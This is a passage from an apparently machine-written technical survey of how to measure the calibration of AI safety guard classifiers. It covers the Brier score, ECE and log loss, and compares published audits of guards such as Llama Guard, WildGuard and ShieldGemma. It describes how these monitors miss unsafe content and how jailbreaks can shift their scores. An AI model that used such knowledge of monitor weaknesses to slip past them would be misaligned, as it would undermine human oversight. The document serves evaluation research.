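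Suppose the true probability that a response is unsafe is q, and a guard gives it a score of p. The squared difference is (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. The expected Brier score is therefore lowest only when the classifier outputs the true probability. If q is 0.7, an output of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, an output of 0.9 has 0.25, and an output of 1 has 0.30.

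A measure with this property is strictly proper. A measure is proper, but not strictly proper, if the true probability gives the best expected value but other values can tie with it. Gneiting and Raftery's example is a measure that depends only on whether the outcome forecast as most probable happened, which amounts to accuracy. When q is 0.7, scores of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all give the same verdict and expected accuracy, so accuracy gives a developer no reason to prefer 0.7.

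The ECE is not proper. If a response with score p is alone in its bin, its contribution depends on |p − y|, which has an expected value of q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, where q is the true probability that y = 1. When q is 0.7, a score of 0.7 gives 0.42, but a score of 1 gives only 0.30. The Brier score is proper because it squares the difference instead of taking its absolute value.

Larger bins reduce this problem but don't solve it. Suppose 100 responses each have a 70% chance of being unsafe and another 100 each have a 30% chance. One guard gives them scores of 0.7 and 0.3, which are exactly right. The labels still vary by chance, so its expected ECE is about 0.037. Another guard gives all 200 responses a score of 0.5. Its expected ECE is about 0.026, because chance variation averages out better in one bin of 200 than in two bins of 100. The Brier score correctly ranks the first guard as better,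 with an expected value of 0.21 against 0.25 for the second. Even with unlimited data, ECE couldn't distinguish the guards, because it would be 0 for both.

Choosing between guards by ECE alone could therefore lead to picking the less informative one, so it is safer to report a proper score as well. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses the ECE as its main measure for image classifiers, but also reports the Brier score and log loss to check that its findings don't depend on that choice.

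### Log loss

Log loss is the other strictly proper score in common use. For each item, one takes the probability that the guard gave to the correct label and calculates the negative of its natural logarithm, then averages over all items:

L = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Only ln pᵢ remains if the response is unsafe (yᵢ = 1), and only ln(1 − pᵢ) remains if it is safe. Log loss is also called negative log-likelihood (NLL) or cross-entropy. Guo and colleagues define it without dividing by n, so their version grows with the size of the test set.

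Log loss and the Brier score penalize confident errors very differently. The table shows how much a single safe response contributes to each score, depending on the predicted probability that it is unsafe.

| Unsafe probability of a safe response | Squared difference | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.9801 | 4.61 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 9.21 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Raising a safe item's score from 0.99 to 0.9999 increases the squared difference by 2% but doubles the log loss. The Brier score therefore barely reflects the change, even though one in a hundred items that a calibrated guard scores 0.99 is safe, compared with one in ten thousand at 0.9999. For a guard that computes its probability from two label tokens, the log loss of a confident error is roughly the difference between their logits, about 4.6 at 0.99 and 9.2 at 0.9999.

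A single mistake makes the log loss of hard labels infinite. Evaluators can avoid this by capping the scores, but the result then depends on the cap. With the three mistakes among the ten responses, limiting scores to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 gives a log loss of about 2.8, and a range of 0.000001 to 0.999999 gives about 4.1.

The guard's own scores on the ten responses have a log loss of 0.701. Answering 0.5 to everything gives 0.693, so the guard does slightly worse than a constant on this measure, although its Brier score is better (0.2245 against 0.25). Siegert's subtractions also work for log loss. The group frequencies have a log loss of 0.588, so the reliability term is 0.701 − 0.588 = 0.113 and the resolution term is 0.693 − 0.588 = 0.105. The guard does worse than the constant because miscalibration raises its log loss slightly more than separating the responses lowers it.

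Two strictly proper scores can disagree like this because they weight decision thresholds differently. Suppose an operator blocks every response that scores above a threshold c, where a false alarm has a loss of c and a missed unsafe response has a loss of 1 − c. Gneiting and Raftery describe how each proper score corresponds to a weighting of these thresholds. The Brier score weights all values of c equally. Log loss weights them by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. Log loss is therefore more relevant to an operator who blocks at very low risks, although a single wrong label from the judge can also distort it more.

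Log loss is also a standard training objective for neural networks, but minimising a proper score on the training data doesn't guarantee calibration on new data. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further just by becoming more confident. During part of the training of one of their image classifiers, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test log loss got worse.

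### When the reference is itself a probability

For a response that is still being generated, the reference can be a soft label, such as the share of sampled continuations that a judge finds unsafe. The corresponding score is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the reference risk:

S = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − rᵢ)²

Here rᵢ is the reference risk of item i. The formula looks like the Brier score, but its values are not directly comparable with Brier scores. The expected Brier score of an item with true risk r is (p − r)² + r(1 − r), by the identity in the proof above. The term r(1 − r) is the variance of the outcome and does not depend on p. If the reference is the true risk, S contains only the (p − r)² term.

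Suppose the true risks of the ten responses equal their group frequencies of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. The guard's mean squared error would be 0.0245 against those risks, but it is 0.2245 against the 0/1 labels because the outcome variance adds 0.20. Both figures describe the same predictions, yet someone who read them as the Brier scores of two guards would conclude that one was nine times better than the other.

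Both measures should still rank guards in the same order on the same items, because the outcome variance does not depend on the predictions. But percentage improvements are not comparable between the two. Correcting the ten scores to match the true risks would reduce S by 100% but the Brier score by only 11%.

In practice, the reference risk is an estimate, and some of the outcome variance remains. If the label is the share of unsafe results among k independent continuations, the expected squared difference is

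(p − r)² + r(1 − r)/k.

With one continuation, this is the ordinary Brier score. If the true risk is 0.375, even a perfect prediction has an expected squared difference of 0.234 with one continuation and 0.029 with eight, the number used in *SingProbe Technical Report*. Studies that sample different numbers of continuations will therefore report different values for equally good predictions, unless they subtract this sampling variance.

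## When a good calibration figure misleads

A guard model can have a good ECE and Brier score and still be useless to an operator. A small test set can also make a perfectly calibrated guard look miscalibrated.

### The constant forecast

Suppose reviewers label 10,000 responses from an assistant's ordinary traffic and find 200 (2%) unsafe. A guard that gives every response the base rate, 0.02, is calibrated but useless. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "climatological forecast", a term from meteorology for predicting the long-run average every day.

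The table compares it with a guard that always answers "safe" and with a working guard. The working guard flags 376 responses, of which 180 are unsafe. It catches 90% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones.

| Guard | Unsafe responses flagged | ECE | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 for everything | 0 of 200 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0 |
| Always "safe" (0 for everything) | 0 of 200 | 0.02 | 0.0200 | −0.02 |
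| Working guard, hard labels | 180 of 200 | 0.0216 | 0.0216 | −0.10 |
| Working guard, scores of 0.48 and 0.002 | 180 of 200 | about 0 | 0.0114 | 0.42 |

The skill scores use the constant forecast as the reference, so they equal 1 − B/0.0196, where B is the guard's Brier score. They make the last row easier to interpret, because 0.0114 and 0.0196 both look tiny even though the guard achieves 42% of the possible improvement over the constant forecast.

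With hard labels, the working guard gets a worse Brier score than a guard that never flags anything, because it makes 216 mistakes (20 misses and 196 false alarms) while the other guard makes only 200, all misses. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that the Brier score can favour naive systems when an event is rare. But if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the working guard's weighted total is 20 × 9 + 196 = 376 and the other guard's is 1,800. A negative skill score therefore doesn't show that a guard's verdicts are worthless, and anyone evaluating hard labels should also look at the miss and false-alarm rates.

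A skill score near 0 is ambiguous too. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that even perfect predictions score close to the constant forecast if the true risks are all close to the average. This could happen with very short prefixes, which contain almost nothing to distinguish a response that will turn out unsafe from one that won't.

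Real classifiers rarely give every item the same score, but some come close. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Probabilistic Uncertainty Estimation for Parallel Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems*, describe confidences that cluster in a narrow band as "trivially calibrated". A classifier can also have a low ECE and still miss many items. Of the five models that Hu ranks, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest ECE and the highest miss rate, 54%.

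### Small test sets inflate the ECE

Suppose a bin contains 20 responses with a score of 0.5, and each really has a 50% chance of being unsafe. The guard is perfectly calibrated, but there is only an 18% chance that exactly 10 of the 20 are unsafe. On average, the observed frequency differs from 0.5 by 0.088. The ECE counts this difference as calibration error, and random differences in separate bins can't cancel out because the formula takes absolute values.

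If a calibrated guard spreads 200 responses evenly over ten bins, its expected ECE is about 0.07, even though its true calibration error is zero. With 2,000 responses the expected ECE is about 0.022, and with 20,000 about 0.007. This inflation is smaller for scores near 0 or 1, where outcomes vary less. For example, a bin of 20 responses scored 0.98 has an average gap of 0.027. Two guards can therefore have different amounts of inflation on the same test set if their scores are distributed differently.

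Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect with simulated data in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They took a realistic distribution of scores from an image classifier, generated labels for which those scores were perfectly calibrated, and computed the ECE with 15 bins on samples of 200. Over a million repetitions, the ECE was consistently well above its true value of 0.

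Evaluators usually show sampling uncertainty with a bootstrap interval. They draw items at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recompute the ECE. They repeat this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Hu used 2,000 repetitions and found intervals of 0.105 to 0.153 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.343 to 0.395 for Llama-3.1-8B, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference between them.

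A bootstrap interval doesn't remove the inflation. For a well-calibrated guard, resampling adds more chance variation, so the resampled ECEs tend to be even higher than the original. The interval will also almost never include 0, because the ECE can't be negative.

The evaluator can learn more by simulating perfect calibration, as Roelofs and colleagues did, but with the guard's own scores. The evaluator keeps the scores, replaces each label with a random one that is "unsafe" with probability equal to the score, and computes the ECE. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of ECEs a calibrated guard would get on the same test set. If most simulated ECEs fall between 0.05 and 0.09, an actual ECE of 0.07 is no evidence of miscalibration, while 0.15 is strong evidence.

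Hoessly's simulations show that chance affects the Brier score too, although it doesn't raise the expected score. He drew true risks evenly between 0 and 1 and scored predictions that matched them exactly, using samples of 300. The median Brier score was 0.167, and 95% of the scores fell between 0.144 and 0.19. Predictions that were off by up to 0.2 in either direction had a median of 0.179, well inside that range. If two guards were tested on different samples of 300, the worse one could easily get the better score. If both were tested on the same 300 items, most of the variation would cancel and the standard error of the difference would be only about 0.005, so a gap of 0.012 would usually show.

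### Other ways to estimate calibration error

The choice of bins also affects the result. Bins of equal width can be nearly empty in the middle of the range when a guard gives mostly extreme scores. Equal-mass bins each contain the same number of items, and Roelofs and colleagues found that they gave more accurate estimates, but in Hu's data the two kinds of bins gave ECEs within 0.003 of each other for all six models. Equal-mass bins can also cause numerical problems when scores crowd near 0 and 1, because the bin edges can be too close together (*Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes*, 2025).

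A debiased estimator subtracts the error that chance would produce. If 12 of the 20 responses scored 0.5 are unsafe, the gap between the score and the observed frequency is 0.10, and its square is 0.01. The estimated chance variance is 0.6 × 0.4 / 19, or 0.0126, which is larger than the squared gap, so no error remains after the subtraction. Roelofs and colleagues found that this estimator works best for models that are already well calibrated. For miscalibrated models, they got better results from a "sweep", which keeps increasing the number of equal-mass bins as long as the observed frequency never falls from one bin to the next.

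Smooth estimators don't use bins. They estimate the observed frequency at each score as a weighted average over items with similar scores. The evaluator still has to decide how similar the scores must be, unless the estimator chooses this automatically, as some do.

Two proposals from 2026 avoid the inflation in other ways. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) fits a correction to four fifths of the items and tests it on the remaining fifth. For each held-out item, it takes the label minus the score if the correction raises the score, and the score minus the label if the correction lowers the score. It averages these differences, repeating the process so that each fifth is held out once. If the guard is calibrated, the direction of the correction is only a guess, so the average is close to 0. If the scores are too high or too low, the correction usually has the right direction and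 the average recovers most of the gap. The expected value never exceeds the true calibration error.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort the items by score and multiply each item's error (label minus score) by the next item's error. The average of these products estimates the squared calibration error. Suppose a guard scores a group of responses 0.9 when their true risk is 0.7. The errors average −0.2, so the products average 0.04, the square of 0.2. For a calibrated guard, the products average 0, because neighbouring items have independent chance errors. The basic formula assumes that no two scores are equal, so guards that round their scores need the extended version.

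Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that no estimator, including these two methods, can guarantee an accurate answer without assumptions, however large the test set. The true risk might jump between almost identical scores, and no sample would be dense enough to rule this out. Such jumps seem unlikely in a guard model, so the proof is mostly a reason not to treat any estimate as exact.

Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators of calibration error on the scores of 176 classifiers, using simulated labels so that the true error was known. Most of the methods that fit and evaluate on the same items overestimated the average gap in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for variants of V-ECE. But an ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was about as accurate overall as the default V-ECE. The classifiers used tabular data, and many were already well calibrated, so the ranking might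 differ for guard models. For most evaluations, equal-mass bins and a simulated baseline are probably enough.

### Errors that cancel

ECE misses errors that cancel inside a bin, however much data there is. Suppose a guard scores 500 responses 0.01 and another 500 responses 0.09, and 5% of each group are unsafe. With ten bins of equal width, all 1,000 responses fall into the lowest bin. Their average score and the observed frequency of unsafe responses are both 0.05, so the ECE is 0. Yet every score is wrong by 0.04, and an operator who blocks at 0.05 would block one group and pass the other although they are equally risky. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes both this weakness and the sampling error in each bin. The weakness is a particular concern for ordinary traffic, where most scores should be below 0.1. Equal-mass bins help because they divide the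 crowded low end of the scale more finely.

Errors can also cancel between kinds of content, and no choice of bins will reveal this. Suppose a guard gives a score of 0.3 to 100 responses about self-harm and 100 about fraud. If 50 of the first group and 10 of the second are unsafe, the pooled frequency is 60/200, or 0.3, the same as the score. Yet the guard understates the risk for self-harm by 20 percentage points and overstates it for fraud by the same amount. Errors can cancel in the same way between two languages, or between prompts and responses. Computing the calibration figures separately for each group reveals these errors.

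ECE is again inflated when it is calculated for small groups. If a thousand test items are spread evenly over ten harm categories and ten bins, each bin has only ten items, and a calibrated guard with evenly spread scores would have an ECE of about 0.10 in every category. It takes less data to estimate the difference between the average score in a category and the share of its items that are unsafe, which Hoessly calls calibration in the large. With 100 items and a true unsafe rate of 30%, the standard error of this difference is less than 0.05. Its sign also shows whether the scores are too high or too low on average.

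Many evaluations break the ECE down by class, as Hu does for harmful and harmless items. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (2026) found a much higher calibration error for the positive class than for the negative class, whatever the number of bins. Per-class figures can reveal a problem that doesn't show in the overall ECE, but they require careful interpretation if "class" means the true label.

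Suppose a guard assigns a 0.8 probability of being unsafe to 100 responses, of which 80 are unsafe, and a 0.2 probability to 900 responses, of which 180 are unsafe. It is perfectly calibrated, and its top-label confidence is always 0.8. But it flags only 80 of the 260 unsafe responses, or 31%, so ECE computed on the unsafe responses alone is 0.49, mostly because of the ones it missed. Grouping by the guard's verdict avoids this problem, because 80% of its "unsafe" verdicts and 80% of its "safe" verdicts are correct.

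### A changed base rate

Calibration on a test set with many unsafe items doesn't carry over to traffic with few of them. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes the same problem in medicine, where researchers often include extra cases of a rare disease to balance their data.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9. For an item with score s,

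odds of unsafe = [P(s | unsafe) / P(s | safe)] × [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the base rate. The first factor, the likelihood ratio, is how much more common the score is among unsafe items than among safe ones. If this ratio stays the same when the base rate changes from π₀ on the test set to π₁ in the traffic, then

new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

On a balanced test set, π₀/(1 − π₀) is 1. If 1% of the traffic is unsafe, π₁/(1 − π₁) is 1/99. The odds for a score of 0.9 fall from 9 to 9/99, or 0.091, which is a probability of 0.083.

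| Score, calibrated on balanced data | Probability if 5% of traffic is unsafe | Probability if 1% is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

If 1% of traffic is unsafe, an operator who wants to block responses with a true risk of 0.1 or more would need a threshold of about 0.917 on the original scores. A threshold of 0.1 would block responses with a risk as low as about one in 900.

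The correction assumes that unsafe traffic has the same distribution of scores as the unsafe test items, and safe traffic the same distribution as the safe ones. Flores and colleagues consider this reasonable for many diseases, which look the same in a patient however common they are. The assumption is harder to defend for guard models, because test sets such as XSTest contain safe prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones, while most ordinary requests don't look harmful.

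Suppose 90% of unsafe test items and 10% of safe ones score 0.9, a likelihood ratio of 9. At a base rate of 1%, that ratio implies that an item scoring 0.9 has a 0.083 probability of being unsafe. But if only 1% of safe traffic gets that score, the ratio is 90 and the probability is 0.48, almost six times as high. Users who learn to write better jailbreaks would also change the scores of unsafe items.

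The scores also have to be calibrated before the correction. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that classifiers are often overconfident, and the formula carries this error over to the new scores. The formula leaves a score of exactly 0 or 1 unchanged.

The operator usually doesn't know the base rate of the traffic either. *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* (2021) describes a way to estimate it without labels. The operator tries different base rates, corrects all the scores for each one, and chooses the rate that equals the average corrected score. Suppose the guard above gives 10.8% of the traffic a score of 0.9 and the rest a score of 0.1. The method then correctly gives a base rate of 1%. But the method relies on the same assumption. If the share of safe traffic that scores 0.9 is 11% instead of 10%, the estimate rises to 2.2%, more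 than double the true rate.

Labelling a random sample of traffic is safer. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses such a sample to fit one number, then adds it to every item's log-odds so that the average score matches the observed share of positive cases. The sample has to be fairly large. If 1% of responses are unsafe, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about ten unsafe ones, give or take three.

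### Easy items and the threshold

The ECE and the Brier score average over all items, and most traffic is easy to classify. Suppose a guard gives 9,900 of 10,000 responses a score of 0.001, and ten of these are unsafe, almost exactly as predicted. It gives the other 100 a score of 0.05, but 30 of them are unsafe. The ECE is only about 0.0025, because the gap of 0.25 applies to 1% of the responses. An operator who blocks at 0.1 would pass all 100, including 30 of the 40 unsafe responses in the set. Correcting their score to 0.30 would block them but improve the Brier score by only 0.0006.

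Flores and colleagues note that a decision with a fixed threshold only requires items scored above the threshold to have a risk above it, and items scored below to have a risk below it. A guard that outputs 0.99 when the risk is 0.6 still makes the right decision at a threshold of 0.1. If the base rate or the seriousness of a mistake might change, the scores have to be accurate over the whole range of thresholds the operator might use. It therefore makes sense to report the calibration gap in a band around the threshold, along with the number of items in the band. Random samples may contain few such items, so the evaluator may have to label extra ones.

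One can also measure the outcome of the decision directly. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) do this in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* for a classifier that decides when a cheap model can replace an expensive one. They count how often the replacement does badly on a labelled sample and compute an exact upper limit on the true rate. With no failures in 300 cases, the rate is at most 0.76% at 90% confidence. The same calculation applies to a guard if reviewers check 300 randomly chosen responses that it passed and find none unsafe.

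This limit holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, provided that the sample resembles the later traffic. The share of cases they could safely send to the cheap model depended more on how well the scores ranked the cases than on calibration. In one of their experiments, recalibration reduced the ECE from 0.18 to 0.06 but changed that share by at most 2.5 percentage points.

### What a calibration report should state

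- The event that the score predicts, the policy, and who or what supplied the labels, including how often reviewers disagreed.
- Whether the figures use the unsafe probability or top-label confidence, and which version of the Brier score.
- The number of items, the share that are unsafe, and the expected share in deployment, with any correction for the difference.
- The ECE with the number and type of bins, a bootstrap interval, and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated guard would get on the same scores.
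- The Brier score and the skill score relative to the base rate.
- The average score and the observed frequency for each verdict, harm category and language, with the number of items in each.
- The miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the calibration gap near the threshold in use.
- For soft labels, how the evaluator adapted the ECE, for which *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) proposes a version.

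## How well calibrated published guard models are

Three studies published between 2024 and 2026 compared the calibration of several guard models. They found average ECEs between about 0.08 and 0.29 for dedicated guards. Their results differ on which guards are best calibrated, and their figures for the same guard on the same benchmark differ by up to nearly a factor of four.

| | Liu and colleagues | Hu | *Safety Reconstructed* |
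|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2024 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Models | 9 guards | 4 guards, 6 general-purpose models | 13 guards |
| Datasets | 12 | 7 (6 for the guards) | 7 |
| Unsafe items | 13% to 100% | about 50% | none in one dataset, mixed in the others |
| Who ran it | outside researchers | outside researcher | developers of one of the guards |

### The first audit

Liu and colleagues tested six guards on seven prompt datasets and nine guards on four response datasets. A twelfth dataset, of jailbreaks, supplied both prompts and responses. The table gives the average ECEs without the jailbreak dataset. The middle column is recalculated without SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench Prompt, two prompt datasets in which every item is unsafe.

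| Guard | Prompts | Prompts, without the all-unsafe sets | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.227 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.207 | 0.232 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.192 | 0.240 |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 0.227 | 0.197 | 0.261 |
| Aegis-Guard-P | 0.220 | 0.155 | 0.194 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.181 | 0.188 |
| HarmBench-Llama | | | 0.280 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | | | 0.178 |
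| MD-Judge | | | 0.114 |

WildGuard has the lowest average ECE on prompts and MD-Judge the lowest on responses. But WildGuard's lead depends on two datasets that contain only unsafe prompts. Every "safe" verdict on these datasets is wrong, so ECE mostly reflects how many prompts the guard missed. On HarmBench Prompt, one of the two, the original Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.681 and WildGuard 0.063. Without these two datasets, Aegis-Guard-P (the "permissive" version) has the lowest average, and all six guards are within about 0.05 of each other.

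A guard's calibration can also be much worse on data unlike its own. HarmBench-Llama, built to judge whether jailbreaks succeeded, had an ECE of 0.151 on HarmBench's responses and 0.525 on WildGuard's.

### Overconfidence

Much of this error is overconfidence. Liu and colleagues report it for six of the nine guards: the three Llama Guards, WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers. The paper's appendix reports that Aegis-Guard-D, Aegis-Guard-P and MD-Judge were not overconfident. Yet Aegis-Guard-D has one of the higher average ECEs on responses. A high ECE alone therefore doesn't show that a guard is overconfident, because underconfidence also raises ECE.

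Hu found that all six general-purpose models tested were overconfident. On average, their confidence in their verdicts was 94%, but their accuracy was 74%. Both audits also included attempts to correct the scores, which worked better for Hu's general-purpose models than for the guards.

Comparing a guard model's ECE with its error rate is one way to judge how overconfident it is. A model that is always certain, as with hard labels, has an ECE equal to its error rate. An ECE close to the error rate therefore means that the scores hardly distinguish doubtful verdicts from reliable ones.

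| Model | Error rate | ECE | Miss rate | ECE, harmful items | ECE, benign items | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.126 | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.172 | 1.534 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.168 | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.264 | 1.506 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.205 | 0.195 | 0.261 | 0.250 | 0.139 | 2.441 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.197 | 0.102 | 0.085 | 0.322 | 1.263 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.127 | 0.541 | 0.310 | 0.063 | 0.730 |
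| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.368 | 0.077 | 0.030 | 0.730 | 1.422 |

Gemma-2-9B and the two Qwen models gave nearly every item a score close to 0 or 1. When their raw scores were treated as probabilities, all six models had a higher log loss than 0.693, the result of assigning 0.5 to every item. Their classifications were still useful, since all but Llama-3.1-8B were right on at least two thirds of a balanced test set.

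### Two misleadingly low figures

OLMo-2-7B has the lowest ECE of the five models that Hu ranks, although it missed 54% of the harmful items. (He leaves Qwen2.5-32B out of the ranking because he ran it at mixed numerical precision.) ECE compares confidence with accuracy, so an inaccurate model can have a low ECE if its confidence is also low. OLMo-2-7B's average confidence was only about 0.80, not far above its accuracy of 0.68. Gemma-2-9B was wrong half as often, but its confidence averaged more than 0.99.

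The ECE also does not distinguish between wrongly flagging an item and failing to flag one. OLMo-2-7B answered "do not flag" for about 72% of the items, and more than a third of those should have been flagged. This makes it dangerous to use as a filter, even if its ECE is low.

OLMo-2-7B's first place also depends on how the datasets are combined. On BeaverTails, a set of prompts with responses, it missed 94% of the harmful items and had an ECE of 0.446. On Aegis its ECE was 0.039. Its average ECE over the seven datasets is 0.172, against 0.171 for Gemma-2-9B, so it no longer ranks first. Hu pooled all the items because chance inflates an ECE computed on only 200 items, and this inflation probably explains part of the difference. But pooling also allows overconfidence on one dataset to cancel underconfidence on another.

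Llama-3.1-8B's ECE of 0.030 on harmful items is even less informative, because the model gave nearly the same answer to everything. It flagged 92% of the harmful items and 85% of the benign ones, with a confidence of about 0.9 in both cases. Flagging a harmful item is always correct, so its accuracy on those items was 92%, close to its confidence. On the benign items, where flagging is an error, its accuracy was 15% and its ECE was 0.730.

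On this balanced set, Llama-3.1-8B's flags were right only about 52% of the time, barely better than flagging items at random.

### Dedicated guards against general-purpose models

Hu ran four guards on the same items, except those from the dataset of everyday moral judgments, which the guards' policies don't cover. The error rate in this table is the average of the false-alarm and miss rates.

| Guard | False alarms | Misses | Error rate | ECE |
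|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.048 | 0.345 | 0.197 | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.131 | 0.109 | 0.120 | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.038 | 0.502 | 0.270 | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 0.187 | 0.167 | 0.177 | 0.076 |
| Average general-purpose model | 0.329 | 0.182 | 0.256 | 0.205 |

All four guards had a lower ECE than the general-purpose models' average of 0.205. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the datasets of the same names. Without those overlaps, the guards' average ECE was 0.13, still well below the general-purpose average.

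However, Llama-3.1-8B raises the general-purpose average considerably. On the six datasets used for the guards, Qwen2.5-32B averages 0.138, better than both Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Fine-tuning a model as a guard doesn't seem to guarantee better calibration than a larger general-purpose model has.

The Aegis guard is less overconfident than the others. Its ECE is 43% of its error rate, compared with 79% for Llama Guard 3 and 77% for WildGuard. In the first audit, too, the Aegis guards were among the few that were not overconfident.

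ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, mostly because its policy lists only four types of harm and BeaverTails has a much broader list. A score near 0 could be correct under ShieldGemma's policy and still count as a confident error on BeaverTails. It would also be an error for an operator with the broader policy, but scoring more carefully under ShieldGemma's policy would not fix it.

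### Newer guards and the size of their worst errors

*Safety Reconstructed* covers more recent models. Its figures are averages over seven datasets, none of which the researchers used to train their own guard, LLaDA-Guard.

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.326 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.474 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.479 |
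| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 0.118 | 0.108 | 0.353 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.404 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.502 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.687 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.483 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.487 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.516 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.198 | 0.183 | 0.642 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.258 | 0.207 | 0.626 |

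LLaDA-Guard is best on all three measures in its developers' own comparison, but its lead in ECE is small. The paper's abstract compares its ECE with Qwen3Guard's 0.138, but Llama Guard 3, a 2024 model, is less than one percentage point behind LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard has the lowest ECE on only one of the seven individual datasets.

One of those datasets, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that look suspicious, such as a question about killing a mosquito, so its ECE mainly measures false alarms. Without PHTest, LLaDA-Guard still has the lowest ECE at 0.077, but WildGuard moves up to second with 0.088 and Llama Guard 3 falls from second to fifth with 0.098.

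The researchers also ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts "controversial" content as unsafe. This probably hurt its results on datasets with more permissive labels. On ToxicChat, for example, its F1 score matches the one its developers reported for strict mode, which was well below their loose-mode score. The choice of mode therefore likely explains part of Qwen3Guard's high ECE, but the paper does not give the ECE for loose mode.

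Llama Guard 4's ECE and Brier score are in the middle of the table, but its log loss is more than three times that of Llama Guard 3 and more than twice the 0.693 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get. This is probably because some of its wrong predictions are extremely confident, and log loss penalises those far more than the Brier score does.

Dividing a guard's log loss by its Brier score gives a rough estimate of how confident the guard is when it is wrong. If nearly all of the Brier score comes from errors made with near certainty, the score roughly equals the share of such errors, so the result is the average log loss per error. For Llama Guard 3 this is 0.474/0.098, or 4.8, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 125 for the correct label. For Llama Guard 4 it is 1.687/0.127, or 13.3, which corresponds to about 1 in 600,000.

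Fewer but worse errors could produce the same average. If the researchers' software kept probabilities from falling below 10⁻¹⁵, as some programs do, each error made with complete certainty would have a log loss of 34.5, and such errors on 3.5% of the items would account for the whole difference between the two Llama Guards. The paper doesn't break the log loss down by dataset, so the difference could also come from a single dataset.

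Under any of these explanations, raising the threshold from 0.99 to 0.9999 wouldn't remove Llama Guard 4's worst false alarms, and its worst misses would still score below any practical threshold.

A guard's design can limit such errors. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, which reads text and images and compares its internal representation of a conversation with six learned reference vectors, two for safe content and four for harmful content. Its scoring formula keeps the logit between −10 and 10, so the probability stays between about 0.00005 and 0.99995, and no single error can have a log loss much above 10.

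Na reports an ECE of 0.043 for ResponseGuard. This is lower than any average in the table above, but it comes from different data and from the guard's own developer. He did not test whether the design of this last step improved the calibration.

For comparison, Na examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, but its F1 score on harmful responses was 76.6, so many of those scores must have been wrong. When he had it reason again from scratch, its verdict changed on only 2.5% of text items and 7.8% of image items. Sampling it repeatedly would therefore show little more uncertainty than its scores do.

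### Jailbreaks and responses from different models

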